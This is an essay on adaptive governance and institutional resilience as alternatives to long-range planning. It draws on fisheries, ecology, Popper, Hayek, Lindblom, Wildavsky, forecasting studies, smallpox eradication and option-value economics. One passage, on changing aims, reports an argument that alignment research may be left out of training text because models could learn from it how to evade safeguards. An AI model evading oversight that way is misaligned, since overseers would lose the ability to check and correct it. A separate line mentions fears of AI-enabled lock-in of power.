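# Adaptive governance and institutional resilience as alternatives to long-horizon strategic planning

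## What adaptive governance means

Adaptive governance is a way of arranging collective decisions so that the people who make them can monitor results, settle conflicts and revise their own rules as conditions change. The idea developed in the study of fisheries, forests and rivers, which still provides most of the evidence about it. It also bears on the much wider question of how a society that cares about the coming centuries should act now, when nobody can describe in advance how technology will change.

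In long-horizon strategic planning, a government or movement chooses a distant goal, works out which path seems most likely to reach it, and commits present money and law to that path. Adaptive governance instead puts resources into institutions that can detect and correct errors. The two approaches usually overlap, since most plans allow for some revision and every institution serves some purpose, but they differ in whether resources go mainly to following a chosen path or to being able to change it.

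Canada's northern cod fishery shows the difference on a small scale. In 1977, after the stock off its eastern coast had nearly collapsed, Canada claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 200 miles. During the 1980s government scientists estimated that the stock was rebuilding, and the government committed itself to that forecast by setting generous catch limits, letting the number of licensed fishers grow considerably and subsidising new vessels. In 1992 it had to stop all fishing for northern cod. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, trace much of the failure to poor information. The scientists had treated several distinct populations as one stock and calibrated their estimates on the offshore catch. Inshore fishers, who were landing smaller and smaller fish, doubted the assessments, but officials ignored them.

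Maine's lobster fishers had their own formal and informal institutions, which strongly influenced the state's rules, and the fishers largely complied. Top-down rules governed Maine's inshore groundfish (cod and its relatives). Those rules were based on models the fishers did not believe, and compliance was poor. Dietz and colleagues credit the lobster rules with probably saving that fishery, though not with the boom in catches after 1986. A comparison between different species cannot isolate the effect of the rules, and fifteen years is too short to show long-run results. Still, Canada had a goal, a forecast and a budget for its cod, but no way for the people who first saw trouble to change the quota.

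### Resilience and stability

The idea comes mainly from an ecology paper, Holling's (1973) *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*. It distinguished two properties that other ecologists tended to treat as one, although a system can have much of one and little of the other. Holling defined stability as the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. He defined resilience as the ability to absorb change and disturbance while the relationships among the system's parts persist.

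The fir forests of eastern Canada have high resilience and low stability. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the trees, is very rare in most years. When a run of unusually dry years coincides with mature stands of balsam fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its predators and parasites can control it, and it destroys much of the mature fir. This makes room for spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, while young fir grows densely underneath. These large swings in population keep all the species in the forest.

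Lake Michigan's trout fishery, by contrast, was stable but had little resilience. The annual catch stayed around six million pounds from 1898 to 1940, rose for four years and then crashed. By the 1950s the trout were close to extinction. The sea lamprey, a predator that spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, probably triggered the collapse, though lampreys were still very scarce when it happened. Holling argued that decades of heavy harvesting had already left the fishery unable to absorb a shock, with no obvious sign in the catch record, and that some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come.

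The system behaves roughly like a ball in a bowl with a slice cut out of one side. Stability is how quickly the ball settles, which depends on the slope near the bottom. Resilience depends on the size of the region from which the ball still rolls back to the bottom (the "domain of attraction") and on the height of the cut's lowest point above the bottom. Managers who aim for a steady maximum yield look only at the ball's position near the bottom, and their harvesting may be deepening the cut. Holling conceded that his sample of cases was biased and included few long records, and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. He advised managers to start by recognising their ignorance and to emphasise "the need to keep options open". He argued that this approach requires no precise forecast, only systems that can absorb events in whatever form they arrive.

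Lindseth notes in *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* that the term "resilience" has spread from Holling's 1973 paper into public health preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, where it has become a standard for systems to meet. In this usage, institutional resilience is an institution's capacity to keep performing its function through a shock, changing its form if necessary. An ecosystem has no assigned purpose, and Holling's concept applies whether or not what persists is desirable. His examples of high resilience included crop pests, which farmers cannot get rid of for that reason. A corrupt ministry may also be resilient, so the institutional definition needs a function worth preserving, which ecology cannot supply.

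### From management to governance

In 1978 Holling and a group of collaborators turned the lesson into a method called adaptive management, which treats a repeated management decision as an experiment. Managers compare rival models of the system, monitor the results and update the models. The method has proved hard to carry out, and *Co-Producing Narratives and Indicators as Catalysts for Adaptive Governance* reports few successful applications to complex problems. It also requires someone who can run the experiment, and a contested river or an international fishing ground may have no such person, or several with different purposes.

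Dietz and colleagues introduced the term "adaptive governance" in 2003 and explained in a note why they preferred it to the older "adaptive management". They thought "governance" better conveys how difficult control is, how often people must act under substantial uncertainty, and the need to reconcile groups that differ in values, interests, power and knowledge. Ostrom, a political scientist, had spent decades studying communities that run shared pastures, forests and irrigation works without a private owner or a state manager. Much of the paper draws on her design principles for such communities.

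The paper's central claim is that successful governance requires rules that evolve, because rules fitted to one state of the world become less effective as the economy and technology change and people find ways around them. It sets out five things that adaptive governance must do.

Adaptive governance must provide trustworthy information at the scale at which people make decisions, including how much experts do not know and where they disagree. The cod assessment did not provide information at the right scale, because it averaged the whole stock into a single figure that hid what was happening inshore.

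Adaptive governance must deal with conflict. "The Struggle to Govern the Commons" treats conflict as unavoidable and sometimes useful, since it can lead to learning if it stays within bounds. On the Mississippi, the Corps of Engineers, the Fish and Wildlife Service, landowners, environmental groups and academics built a model of the river system together and tested it against historical data. Most of them came to trust the model, and they agreed on management options that produced far less conflict than before.

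Adaptive governance must induce people to comply, generally with mild penalties for a first offence and heavier ones for repeat offences, imposed by someone the users accept as legitimate. It must also provide infrastructure, both physical (barbed wire made private grazing rights cheap to enforce) and institutional, such as research and rules that link local bodies to larger ones.

Adaptive governance must also be prepared for change. Some current beliefs are wrong, and fixed rules place too much confidence in what people believe now. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that a system that allows for change and guards against unlikely disasters may do worse in the short run than one tuned to present knowledge.

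To meet these demands at larger scales, they recommend structured dialogue between scientists, users and the interested public. They also recommend nesting institutions in several partly redundant layers and mixing hierarchy, markets and self-government. The redundancy is deliberate because, in their view, giving a central government sole authority over a resource often leads to catastrophic failure. They attribute part of the cod disaster to excessive quotas set by a central government. Mixing forms of governance also helps because people who specialise in evading rules find several kinds of rule harder to beat than one.

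It is less certain how widely this approach works. The authors say that a commons is easier to govern where monitoring is cheap, change is moderate, people know one another, outsiders can be kept out and users support enforcement. They add that few places in the world meet all these conditions. The evidence is strongest for small communities with long records. Their best example at the global scale is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Atmospheric concentrations of these chemicals had been growing faster than those of carbon dioxide, but growth slowed by the early 1990s and concentrations then appeared to stabilise.

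### Competing definitions

The most influential account of adaptive governance is a 2005 review by Carl Folke and colleagues. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #3 Adaptive governance* (2016), which draws on that work, defines it as connecting actors and institutions at several organisational levels so that they can look after ecosystems "in the face of uncertainty and surprise". It emphasises social networks, along with trust, leadership, shared understanding and the ability to handle conflict within them. Chaffin, Gosnell and Cosens (2014), in *A decade of adaptive governance scholarship*, instead define adaptive governance as a range of interactions between actors, networks, organisations and institutions "emerging in pursuit of a desired state".

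Those last words matter because they give the 2014 definition a goal, which somebody must have chosen. Under the Folke definition, a community could practise adaptive governance while its members disagreed about their goals, so long as they kept the ecosystem in working order. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since "looking after" an ecosystem already implies a view of what is worth keeping. *Biomodifying the 'natural'*, an article on regulating biotechnology, draws on Folke and colleagues to describe governance as guiding a system to a more favourable state, and replaces "socio-ecological" with "socio-technical" to apply the idea to technology. Chaffin and colleagues list the role of a desired state among the field's unresolved ambiguities. Defining adaptive governance as monitoring, settling conflicts and revising rules leaves that question open, and has the further advantage of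 fitting a drug regulator as well as a watershed.

The literature is unlikely to settle on one definition of adaptive governance soon. In *Advancing adaptive governance of social-ecological systems through theoretical multiplicity*, Karpouzoglou, Dewulf and Clark (2016) started with 385 articles from 2005 to 2014, kept the 60 that dealt seriously with the concept, and found a general lack of consensus. Most of the 60 concerned rich countries, and water was the most common subject. The reviewers describe power and politics as a grey area, which is a problem for a theory about reconciling groups with unequal power.

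### The cycle and the levels of learning

Most accounts of adaptive governance describe a similar cycle, though they may name its stages differently. People observe the state of the world, interpret what they see, decide, act, and then revise the decision (or the rule behind it) based on what happened. *Visualizing dynamic capabilities as adaptive capacity for municipal water governance* gives the version used by water managers, in which they explore alternative ways to meet an objective, predict the outcomes from current knowledge, implement one or more of the alternatives, and monitor the results. *The adaptive process* reduces the cycle to options, decision and implementation, and adds that failure in any of these disrupts the whole.

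The stages can fail separately, and the remedies differ. Canada collected plenty of data on cod but failed at observation by overlooking the inshore evidence, and at interpretation by treating distinct populations as one stock. Better science might have fixed both problems, but it would not have helped with Maine's groundfish, where the weakness was in action because fishers did not follow the rules. Revision is the easiest stage to leave out, since nothing forces anyone to return to a settled question. According to Dietz and colleagues, the negotiators of a 1994 United States regulation on disinfectant by-products in drinking water reached an interim consensus that included a decision to gather new information and reconsider the rule in light of it.

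Revision can also go to different depths, which researchers on organisations call single-, double- and triple-loop learning. *A conceptual learning analysis of paired after action and intra action reviews*, a study of how health agencies review their handling of emergencies, puts the three as questions: are we doing things right, are we doing the right things, and are we learning right? Single-loop learning changes the action, double-loop learning changes the aims and assumptions behind it, and triple-loop learning changes the institution that does the learning. In the cod fishery, single-loop learning would have meant a smaller quota. Double-loop learning would have meant giving up the assumption of a single stock, or the aim of expanding the fleet. Triple-loop learning would have changed who assesses the fish and whose evidence counts, perhaps by giving inshore fishers a formal part in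 the assessment.

Institutions meant to last for generations would seem to need triple-loop learning, the deepest level, most, but it is the least settled in theory and hard to find in practice. Tosey, Visser and Saunders (2012), in *The origins and conceptualisations of 'triple-loop' learning*, thought its origins and various meanings were confused enough to deserve a critical review. *The value of mortality data to advance learning and decision-making dynamics* found that participants in Mozambique's health system rarely described it. They attributed this mainly to projects that arrived already designed around the agendas of international organisations, and to centralised authority, which often prevented experiments with new routines. Deeper learning also does not translate directly into resilience. *Learning analysis of health system resilience* treats the loops as mechanisms that help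 explain how a health system absorbs, adapts to, transforms under or anticipates a shock, but warns that they do not map neatly onto those four capacities.

### Deep uncertainty, path dependence and lock-in

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel faces risk because the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known, but the result is not. Under deep uncertainty, the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value. Disagreement matters as much as ignorance. Canadian scientists and inshore fishers disagreed about what there was to count when assessing the cod, rather than about probabilities within a shared model, so no calculation of expected yield could have settled their dispute. Over longer periods, people also disagree about which outcomes would be good, and no one can ask the people who will live with the results.

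Path dependence means that where a system can go depends on where it has already been, so removing the cause of a change need not reverse it. Among the examples Holling collected, lake herring and whitefish in the Great Lakes showed no sign of returning to their former numbers after fishing eased, and on arid grazing land in the western United States, cattle and fire prevention let shrubs and trees such as mesquite replace the grass. A 17-year experiment with different intensities of grazing showed that once the trees were large and dense enough to take up most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back, so people had to remove the trees to restore it.

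Lock-in is the extreme form of path dependence, in which a state of affairs, a set of values or a distribution of power has become impossible or prohibitively difficult to change. The extinction of a species is an example. The mesquite is not, since a rancher with enough money can clear it. Some people fear that a small group could use advanced AI to make its power permanent, which would also be lock-in. The distinction is basic to adaptive governance, which relies on correcting errors after they are made and therefore cannot fix an error that results in lock-in.

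### Neighbouring approaches

Several other responses to uncertainty resemble adaptive governance, and governments often combine them. One is robustness, which means choosing a measure that will perform acceptably across many possible futures without alteration. For example, a government might build a sea wall high enough for any plausible tide. An adaptive authority might instead build a lower wall, with foundations wide enough to let it raise the wall later, and monitor the sea level. Robustness suits cases where later changes would be slow or expensive, but it wastes money if the feared conditions never occur.

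Under the precautionary principle, a government restricts a possibly dangerous activity without waiting for proof of harm. This can protect the conditions for learning by preventing mistakes that no one would survive, but a precautionary ban with no provision for review is as rigid as any other fixed rule. Anticipatory governance also works ahead of events, through scenarios and early public debate about technologies that do not yet exist. It overlaps with adaptive governance, since the Stockholm Resilience Centre says that adaptive networks help people anticipate and prepare for change, among other things. The difference is that an adaptive institution must be able to survive when all the imagined futures turn out wrong.

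*Governing for a Healthy Population* describes adaptive governance as a third way between market and state, in which competing users of a resource set policy goals by continually renegotiating the trade-offs between them. Markets are adaptive in one sense, since prices respond to scarcity faster than committees do, but prices do not respond to harms that nobody pays for, and markets do not set their own limits. Adaptive governance can still use markets as instruments. Dietz and colleagues praise the American system of tradable permits for sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, in which companies trade allowances under a fixed limit. They also point out that permit schemes tend not to protect anything the permits do not name, such as other species caught in fishing nets.

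Improvisation is the hardest thing to distinguish from adaptive governance, because so much real adaptation has been improvised. DeCaro, Chaffin and colleagues (2017) write in *Legal and institutional foundations of adaptive environmental governance* that adaptation has typically begun in a crisis, or in a gap left by official bodies, with different groups each working on their own part of the problem. They describe the process as historically more fragmented and reactive than coherent. They think law can improve on this by giving such groups authority, money and ways to coordinate before a crisis, but warn that governments can seldom create the process from above and that heavy legal design may stifle the self-organisation it is meant to support. Adaptive governance therefore differs from muddling through because people have agreed beforehand who monitors conditions, who may change the rules,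 and on what evidence.

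## Why long-range plans go wrong

The case for building capacity instead of planning towards a target rests on four premises:

1. The distant effects of present actions are hard to predict.
2. The aims people hold now may be mistaken.
3. Better information will arrive.
4. People can build institutions that will use that information.

If all four claims are true, a society that cares about the coming centuries should put more of its money and law into noticing and correcting errors, and less into any single path. How much more depends on the case, because a plan keeps much of its value where forecasts lose accuracy slowly or where nearly everyone will go on wanting the same thing. Critics of planning have defended the claims about foresight and aims since the 1940s, when they were mostly criticising revolutionary programmes and centrally run economies.

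### Blueprints and dispersed knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper made an early version of the argument in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. Popper's utopian social engineer believes that rational action needs a goal, so politics must start with a blueprint of the ideal society and then work out the steps towards it. The piecemeal social engineer may also have an ideal, but looks for the worst evils of the present, changes one institution at a time (health insurance, say, or the penal system) and readjusts it when it goes wrong.

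Popper's main objection to utopian planning is that planners lack the knowledge it requires. People learn facts about society from experience, and nobody has experience of rebuilding a whole one. An engineer can design an entire factory on paper only because engineers have already made their mistakes on smaller machines. Rebuilding a society also causes years of inconvenience, so the planners have to ignore many complaints, and in suppressing the unreasonable ones they suppress the reasonable ones too. They then have no way to find out whether their measures are working.

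Popper thought that trying to remake a whole society from a blueprint would lead to dictatorship. A modern government with a thirty-year energy plan is different, but democratic officials can also stop listening, as Canada's did when they ignored inshore fishers' warnings about the cod stock.

Piecemeal reform cannot achieve every improvement. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning in September 1967, and a gradual switch would have killed people. Popper also assumed that a failed reform does little damage and is fairly easy to fix, but some mistakes leave no chance to try again.

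The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of what a central planner would need to know consists of particular facts about times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and much of it goes out of date before anyone could send it to a central office. In Hayek's example, when tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and people who use tin economise on it without needing to know why. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, and that an economy's main task is therefore to adapt quickly. He wanted to leave decisions to the people on the spot.

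The cod fishery fits half of Hayek's argument, since no channel carried what the inshore fishers knew to the people who set the quotas. Prices would not have carried it either, because a rising price for scarce fish gives every boat a reason to go after what is left. Hayek's argument therefore supports local observation better than it supports markets. It also counts against an adaptive agency that observes only from headquarters.

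Hayek was writing about knowledge that somebody already has. Long-range planners also need knowledge that nobody has yet, including much of what would settle a question about 2075.

### Muddling through and bouncing back

Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, applied similar doubts to ordinary administrators, who have no wish to rebuild society. He imagined an official responsible for policy on inflation. Under what he called the root method, the official would rank every relevant value, such as full employment, business profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official would then list every possible policy, from complete central control of prices to no control at all, and compare them using economic theory. Under the branch method, or "successive limited comparisons", the official would aim mainly to keep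 prices level while considering a few other goals, compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expect to repeat the exercise soon.

Lindblom thought the root method impossible for complex problems because it demands more information and intelligence than anyone has. He defended the branch method as protection against lasting mistakes. Officials who move in small steps have already seen what similar steps do, so they don't have to predict anything far outside that experience. Each step also tests the prediction behind the last one, and they can undo an error fairly quickly. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) quotes this passage to argue against the American military's habit of setting controls for a research programme's whole life at the start.

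Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judged that Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has held up well. Lindblom's advice to take small steps is more open to doubt. The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that it works only where present policy is tolerable and where both the problems and the means of dealing with them change little from year to year. In a technological transition both change, and officials may learn little from one small step about the next.

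In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied the argument to dangers, contrasting two strategies for dealing with them. In anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them. Wildavsky had already drawn the contrast in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued there that a rule against any trial without a guarantee of safety would stop nearly everything new, and that a generation that spends vast sums on preventing every risk leaves its successors with less to respond with.

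To anticipate a harm well, people must know what it will be, how probable it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, call these demands "large, often impossibly so". Wildavsky still preferred anticipation where people can predict a change and also know what to do about it, according to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short's (1990) review of his 1988 book. Where they have only one of the two, he leaned towards resilience, because prevention might do more harm than good.

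Wildavsky's earlier writings contain other exceptions. In the 1979 letter, he favored guarding in advance against the most likely and the most dangerous evils, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. He also thought that the less people trust later generations to choose wisely, the more they must prevent now. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that a society in which the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would have to anticipate difficulties from which it could not recover.

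These conditions can conflict, because a danger can be among both the most catastrophic and the least predictable. Wildavsky's 1988 rule then favours resilience, while his writing from the 1970s favours anticipation. Much of the current argument about AI concerns a danger of this kind.

Short thought Wildavsky's book went too far. Wildavsky had reasoned that new things must bring more safety than danger, because society keeps getting safer even as new hazards appear. Short replied that many of these hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered. He credited part of the gain in health to public monitoring, which might never have happened if governments had been as averse to prevention as Wildavsky wished. He also pointed out that the people harmed by the errors in trial and error are often not the people who benefit.

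### How far ahead forecasters can see

Popper, Hayek, Lindblom and Wildavsky argued from principle and example. Few studies have measured how accurate long-range forecasts are, partly because testing a ten-year forecast takes ten years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting just list a few famous hits or misses.

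*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare direct test of long-range forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had been collecting political forecasts since the 1980s, mostly for periods of up to five years. He also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would change or a region secede. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

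To score a forecast, the researchers squared the gap between the probability given, *f*, and the outcome, *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The result, (*f* − *x*)², is called a Brier score. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete certainty in the wrong outcome, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. As a harder benchmark, they used a formula that always gave the actual frequency of such events over the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

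| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: formula | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was about half that of the formula. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the candidates that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists did no better than the other forecasters over any time span. Both groups beat the formula by about a third at five years, but only by about an eighth at 25.

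Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about the good result. They had few forecasters, gave them about a minute per country, and used a scale with no values between 0 and 10%. They had also chosen easy questions, and the period turned out to be calm. The specialists had rated nuclear war less likely than the others did, so a single nuclear war before 2022 would have made their forecasts on that subject less accurate than the others'.

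Most of the forecasters also let risk build up too slowly. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war comes to 63% over a century. Most of those who gave a risk of 10% or more for the first five years gave lower figures for the later periods than this formula implies. Planners who make the same mistake will overestimate how long their assumptions will hold. If there is a 3% chance each year of an event that makes a plan useless, the plan has a 47% chance of lasting 25 years and a 5% chance of lasting a hundred.

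A planner also needs to forecast what will follow if a government does one thing instead of another. The study tested only forecasts of events, such as whether Pakistan would explode a bomb. The effects of a choice are probably harder to foresee, and forecasts of them harder to score, since nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice.

Experts may also disagree about the probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, to discuss threats to human survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. The two groups debated for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

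Forecasts of AI progress have been badly wrong over much shorter periods. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

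These misses are related. Todd traces many of his own to misjudging whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and anyone who got that wrong was likely to be wrong on every benchmark at once. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd was right that the main drivers of progress would keep working.

A few people instead overestimated how fast AI would advance. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. So fairly accurate forecasts were available in early 2025. A government would have had trouble identifying them, though, because the superforecasters, who had the best record in geopolitics, did worst on AI, and the company leaders who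 came close had an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

Distant effects are hard to predict, but the evidence does not show that long-range forecasting is futile. Forecasts are fairly accurate on some subjects and poor on others, and their accuracy falls further into the future. The border forecasts suggest continuing to make long-range forecasts, but relying mainly on those for the next few years and replacing them often.

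### Whether the aim will last

Long-range plans can go wrong even when the forecasts are perfect, because people's goals can change. Popper argued that rebuilding a society takes longer than one leader's lifetime, and that people's ideals will change while the work is under way. The steps already taken may then lead away from the new ideal, and planners who change course run the same risk again. They can escape it only by assuming that one ideal will stay valid for ever and that reason can discover both the ideal and the best means to it. Lindblom similarly concluded from his study of administration that people often cannot say how they rank two values until they face a choice between actual policies, and that "what is desired itself continues to change under reconsideration".

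Some long-range aims were plainly mistaken from the start. Between the 1930s and the 1970s, Swedish authorities sterilised about 63,000 people, partly to improve the heredity of later generations, and the policy had broad political support when it began. Changing an aim does not always improve it, however, since successors may want something worse.

Intermediate aims can go out of date within a few years. Watney gives an example from AI safety in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. Two or three years ago, the consensus was that training text should include research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), so that models would learn what people wanted from them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law passed earlier requiring its inclusion would now be an obstacle.

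Popper thought people judged more reliably when they fought evils than when they pursued ideals, because those who suffer can speak for themselves, and people who disagree about the good society can often agree that a particular misery should end. That is plausible, but people misjudge evils too, as they did when they saw fire as an evil on the grazing land that mesquite took over. The risk of mistaken aims is greatest when planners picture a distant future society in detail, and smallest when they try to remove one well-understood harm.

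### What smallpox eradication shows

In 1959 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to rid the world of smallpox. Progress was slow until 1967, when the programme received a proper budget and a ten-year target. The disease was still infecting at least 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, less than a year late, and in 1980 the WHO's assembly declared smallpox eradicated. The United States and the Soviet Union had both supported this fixed goal through two decades of the Cold War.

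The smallpox eradication programme at first relied on mass vaccination, because its managers expected the disease to die out once 80% of a population had been vaccinated. In crowded parts of India it kept spreading even where reported coverage was high. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, William Foege, an American doctor, and his colleagues did not have enough vaccine for everyone, so they used missionaries' radios to locate cases and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission stopped within months, although much of the population was still unvaccinated. The 1967 plan had provided for surveillance alongside mass vaccination, but over the following years the managers made surveillance and containment their main method. By the mid-1970s Indian health workers were searching for cases house to house.

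The managers succeeded partly because only the goal was fixed and they were free to change their methods, though defenders of planning can fairly say that a general commitment to adapt would never have held so many governments together for so long. A fixed goal alone evidently does not bring success, since the WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria, which began in 1955, also had one. That campaign relied mainly on spraying houses with insecticides such as DDT. It cleared malaria from a number of countries, but mosquitoes became resistant, money ran short, and in 1969 the WHO gave up on eradicating the disease worldwide within a set time.

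The malaria campaign was more rigid than the smallpox campaign, but malaria was also harder to eradicate. Smallpox has no animal host, its rash is easy to recognise, and one dose of a stable vaccine protects for years. Mosquitoes carry malaria, and it can persist in people without symptoms. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of flexible management from the effect of biology.

Smallpox eradication also fits Popper's description of piecemeal reform better than his description of utopia, because it set out to remove a single evil. Doctors had 170 years of experience with vaccination, many countries had already eliminated the disease, and inspectors could check whether it was gone. A long-range plan with these features may well deserve a firm commitment, but the goal of "a good future with advanced AI" has none of them.

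### Choosing capacities without foresight

Limited foresight ought to undermine judgements about capacity as well. People who set up a monitoring agency are betting that it will watch the right things and that somebody will act on what it finds. Baum argues in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* that when people know nothing about a threat, they cannot analyse their resilience to it any more than they can analyse the risk. But Baum adds that ignorance is seldom so complete. During the Black Death, the Venetians knew that something was spreading the disease, though they did not know that it was a bacterium.

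Choosing which capacity to build usually requires a less detailed forecast than choosing which path to follow. A government that stockpiles a vaccine has to predict which disease will come, but one that trains people to trace infections only has to predict that some disease will. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigerian officials responded with the emergency centre and field staff they had built up to fight polio, and held the outbreak to 20 cases. Wildavsky's list of resources for resilience is similarly general, and includes knowledge, wealth, communication and the ability to organise.

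Watney applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a government will need people who can measure what AI systems can do whether progress is fast or slow. Watney estimates that an American centre able to do this properly would cost about $84 million a year. Watney leads public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and is setting up a team there to strengthen such institutions, so the argument is partly a case for the team's own work. Still, funding such a centre is a much smaller gamble than planning around a particular date or kind of AI.

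Choosing which capacities to build is also a bet. Canada's subsidies for fishing vessels in the 1980s increased its capacity to catch cod but did not improve its ability to count them. Being able to act quickly also lets a government do harm quickly. Tetlock and colleagues could check old forecasts against events, but there seems to be no comparable record of past judgements about which capacities would prove useful. The belief that people make those judgements better than they make 25-year predictions rests on the argument about detail and on cases like Nigeria's.

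## What it is worth to keep a choice open

Keeping a choice open usually means giving something up. A government that postpones a dam goes without the electricity for a few years, and one that builds a sea wall on foundations wide enough for a taller wall pays for concrete it may never need. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out how to weigh such losses against the benefit. They considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth undeveloped. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

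An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average benefit of developing the land with the average benefit of preserving it, and the option with the larger benefit is chosen. This treats the two choices as equally final. But development cannot be undone, so only someone who preserves the land can change the decision after learning more. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, restate the result that a decision maker who ignores the prospect of further information always understates the case for preservation.

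Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, derives this in two periods. Let θ be the unknown fact, such as the true value of the ecosystem, and suppose the decision maker postpones the project and learns θ before the second period. They then choose *x*, which is 1 if they go ahead and 0 if they do not, and receive *u*(*x*, θ). If they expect to learn nothing, the best they can do is pick the action with the higher average, worth max E[*u*(*x*, θ)], where E is the average over the possible values of θ. If they expect to learn θ, they can pick the best action in each case, worth E[max *u*(*x*, θ)]. The option value is the difference:

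OV = E[max *u*(*x*, θ)] − max E[*u*(*x*, θ)]

The value of keeping a choice open is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. It is zero if no new information could change the decision, or if none is coming. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide for government economists, notes that there is nothing to gain by delay if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

### A worked example

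In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a government is considering a large project that it could not undo. The project will yield 100 with probability 0.6 and lose 50 otherwise, so committing now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, and it would pass an ordinary analysis. Waiting a few years would cost 15. If the government then knew whether the project would gain or lose, and went ahead only if it would gain, the expected value would be 0.6 × 100 = 60 before the cost of waiting. The option value is therefore 60 − 40 = 20, which is more than the cost of 15. Waiting is worth 60 − 15 = 45, compared with 40 for committing now.

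(Writers on business investment often use "option value" for the net gain, which here is only 5. Traeger wrote his paper largely to separate the two quantities, and calls the 20 "quasi-option value".)

Real institutions are less reliable. Let *q* be the probability that the government learns which case it is in, and *r* the probability that it acts on what it learns. If either step fails, assume the government goes ahead anyway, as it would have done at the start. Waiting is then worth 40 + 20*qr* − 15, which is more than 40 only if *qr* is above 0.75. An institution that manages each step 85% of the time falls short, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72. At 90%, waiting is better, but only by about 1.

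So a weak institution can destroy option value even when the information arrives. If the government is certain to learn the truth but has only a 50% chance of acting on it, waiting is worth 35, which is less than committing on day one. Canada's northern cod fishery was in roughly this position in the 1980s. Officials were ignoring the inshore fishers, so waiting a few more years would not have improved the decision. Waiting is worth even less if an institution that fails to learn or to act stalls, so that the project never happens. Its value is then 60*qr* − 15, which is more than the value of committing on day one only if *qr* exceeds 0.92.

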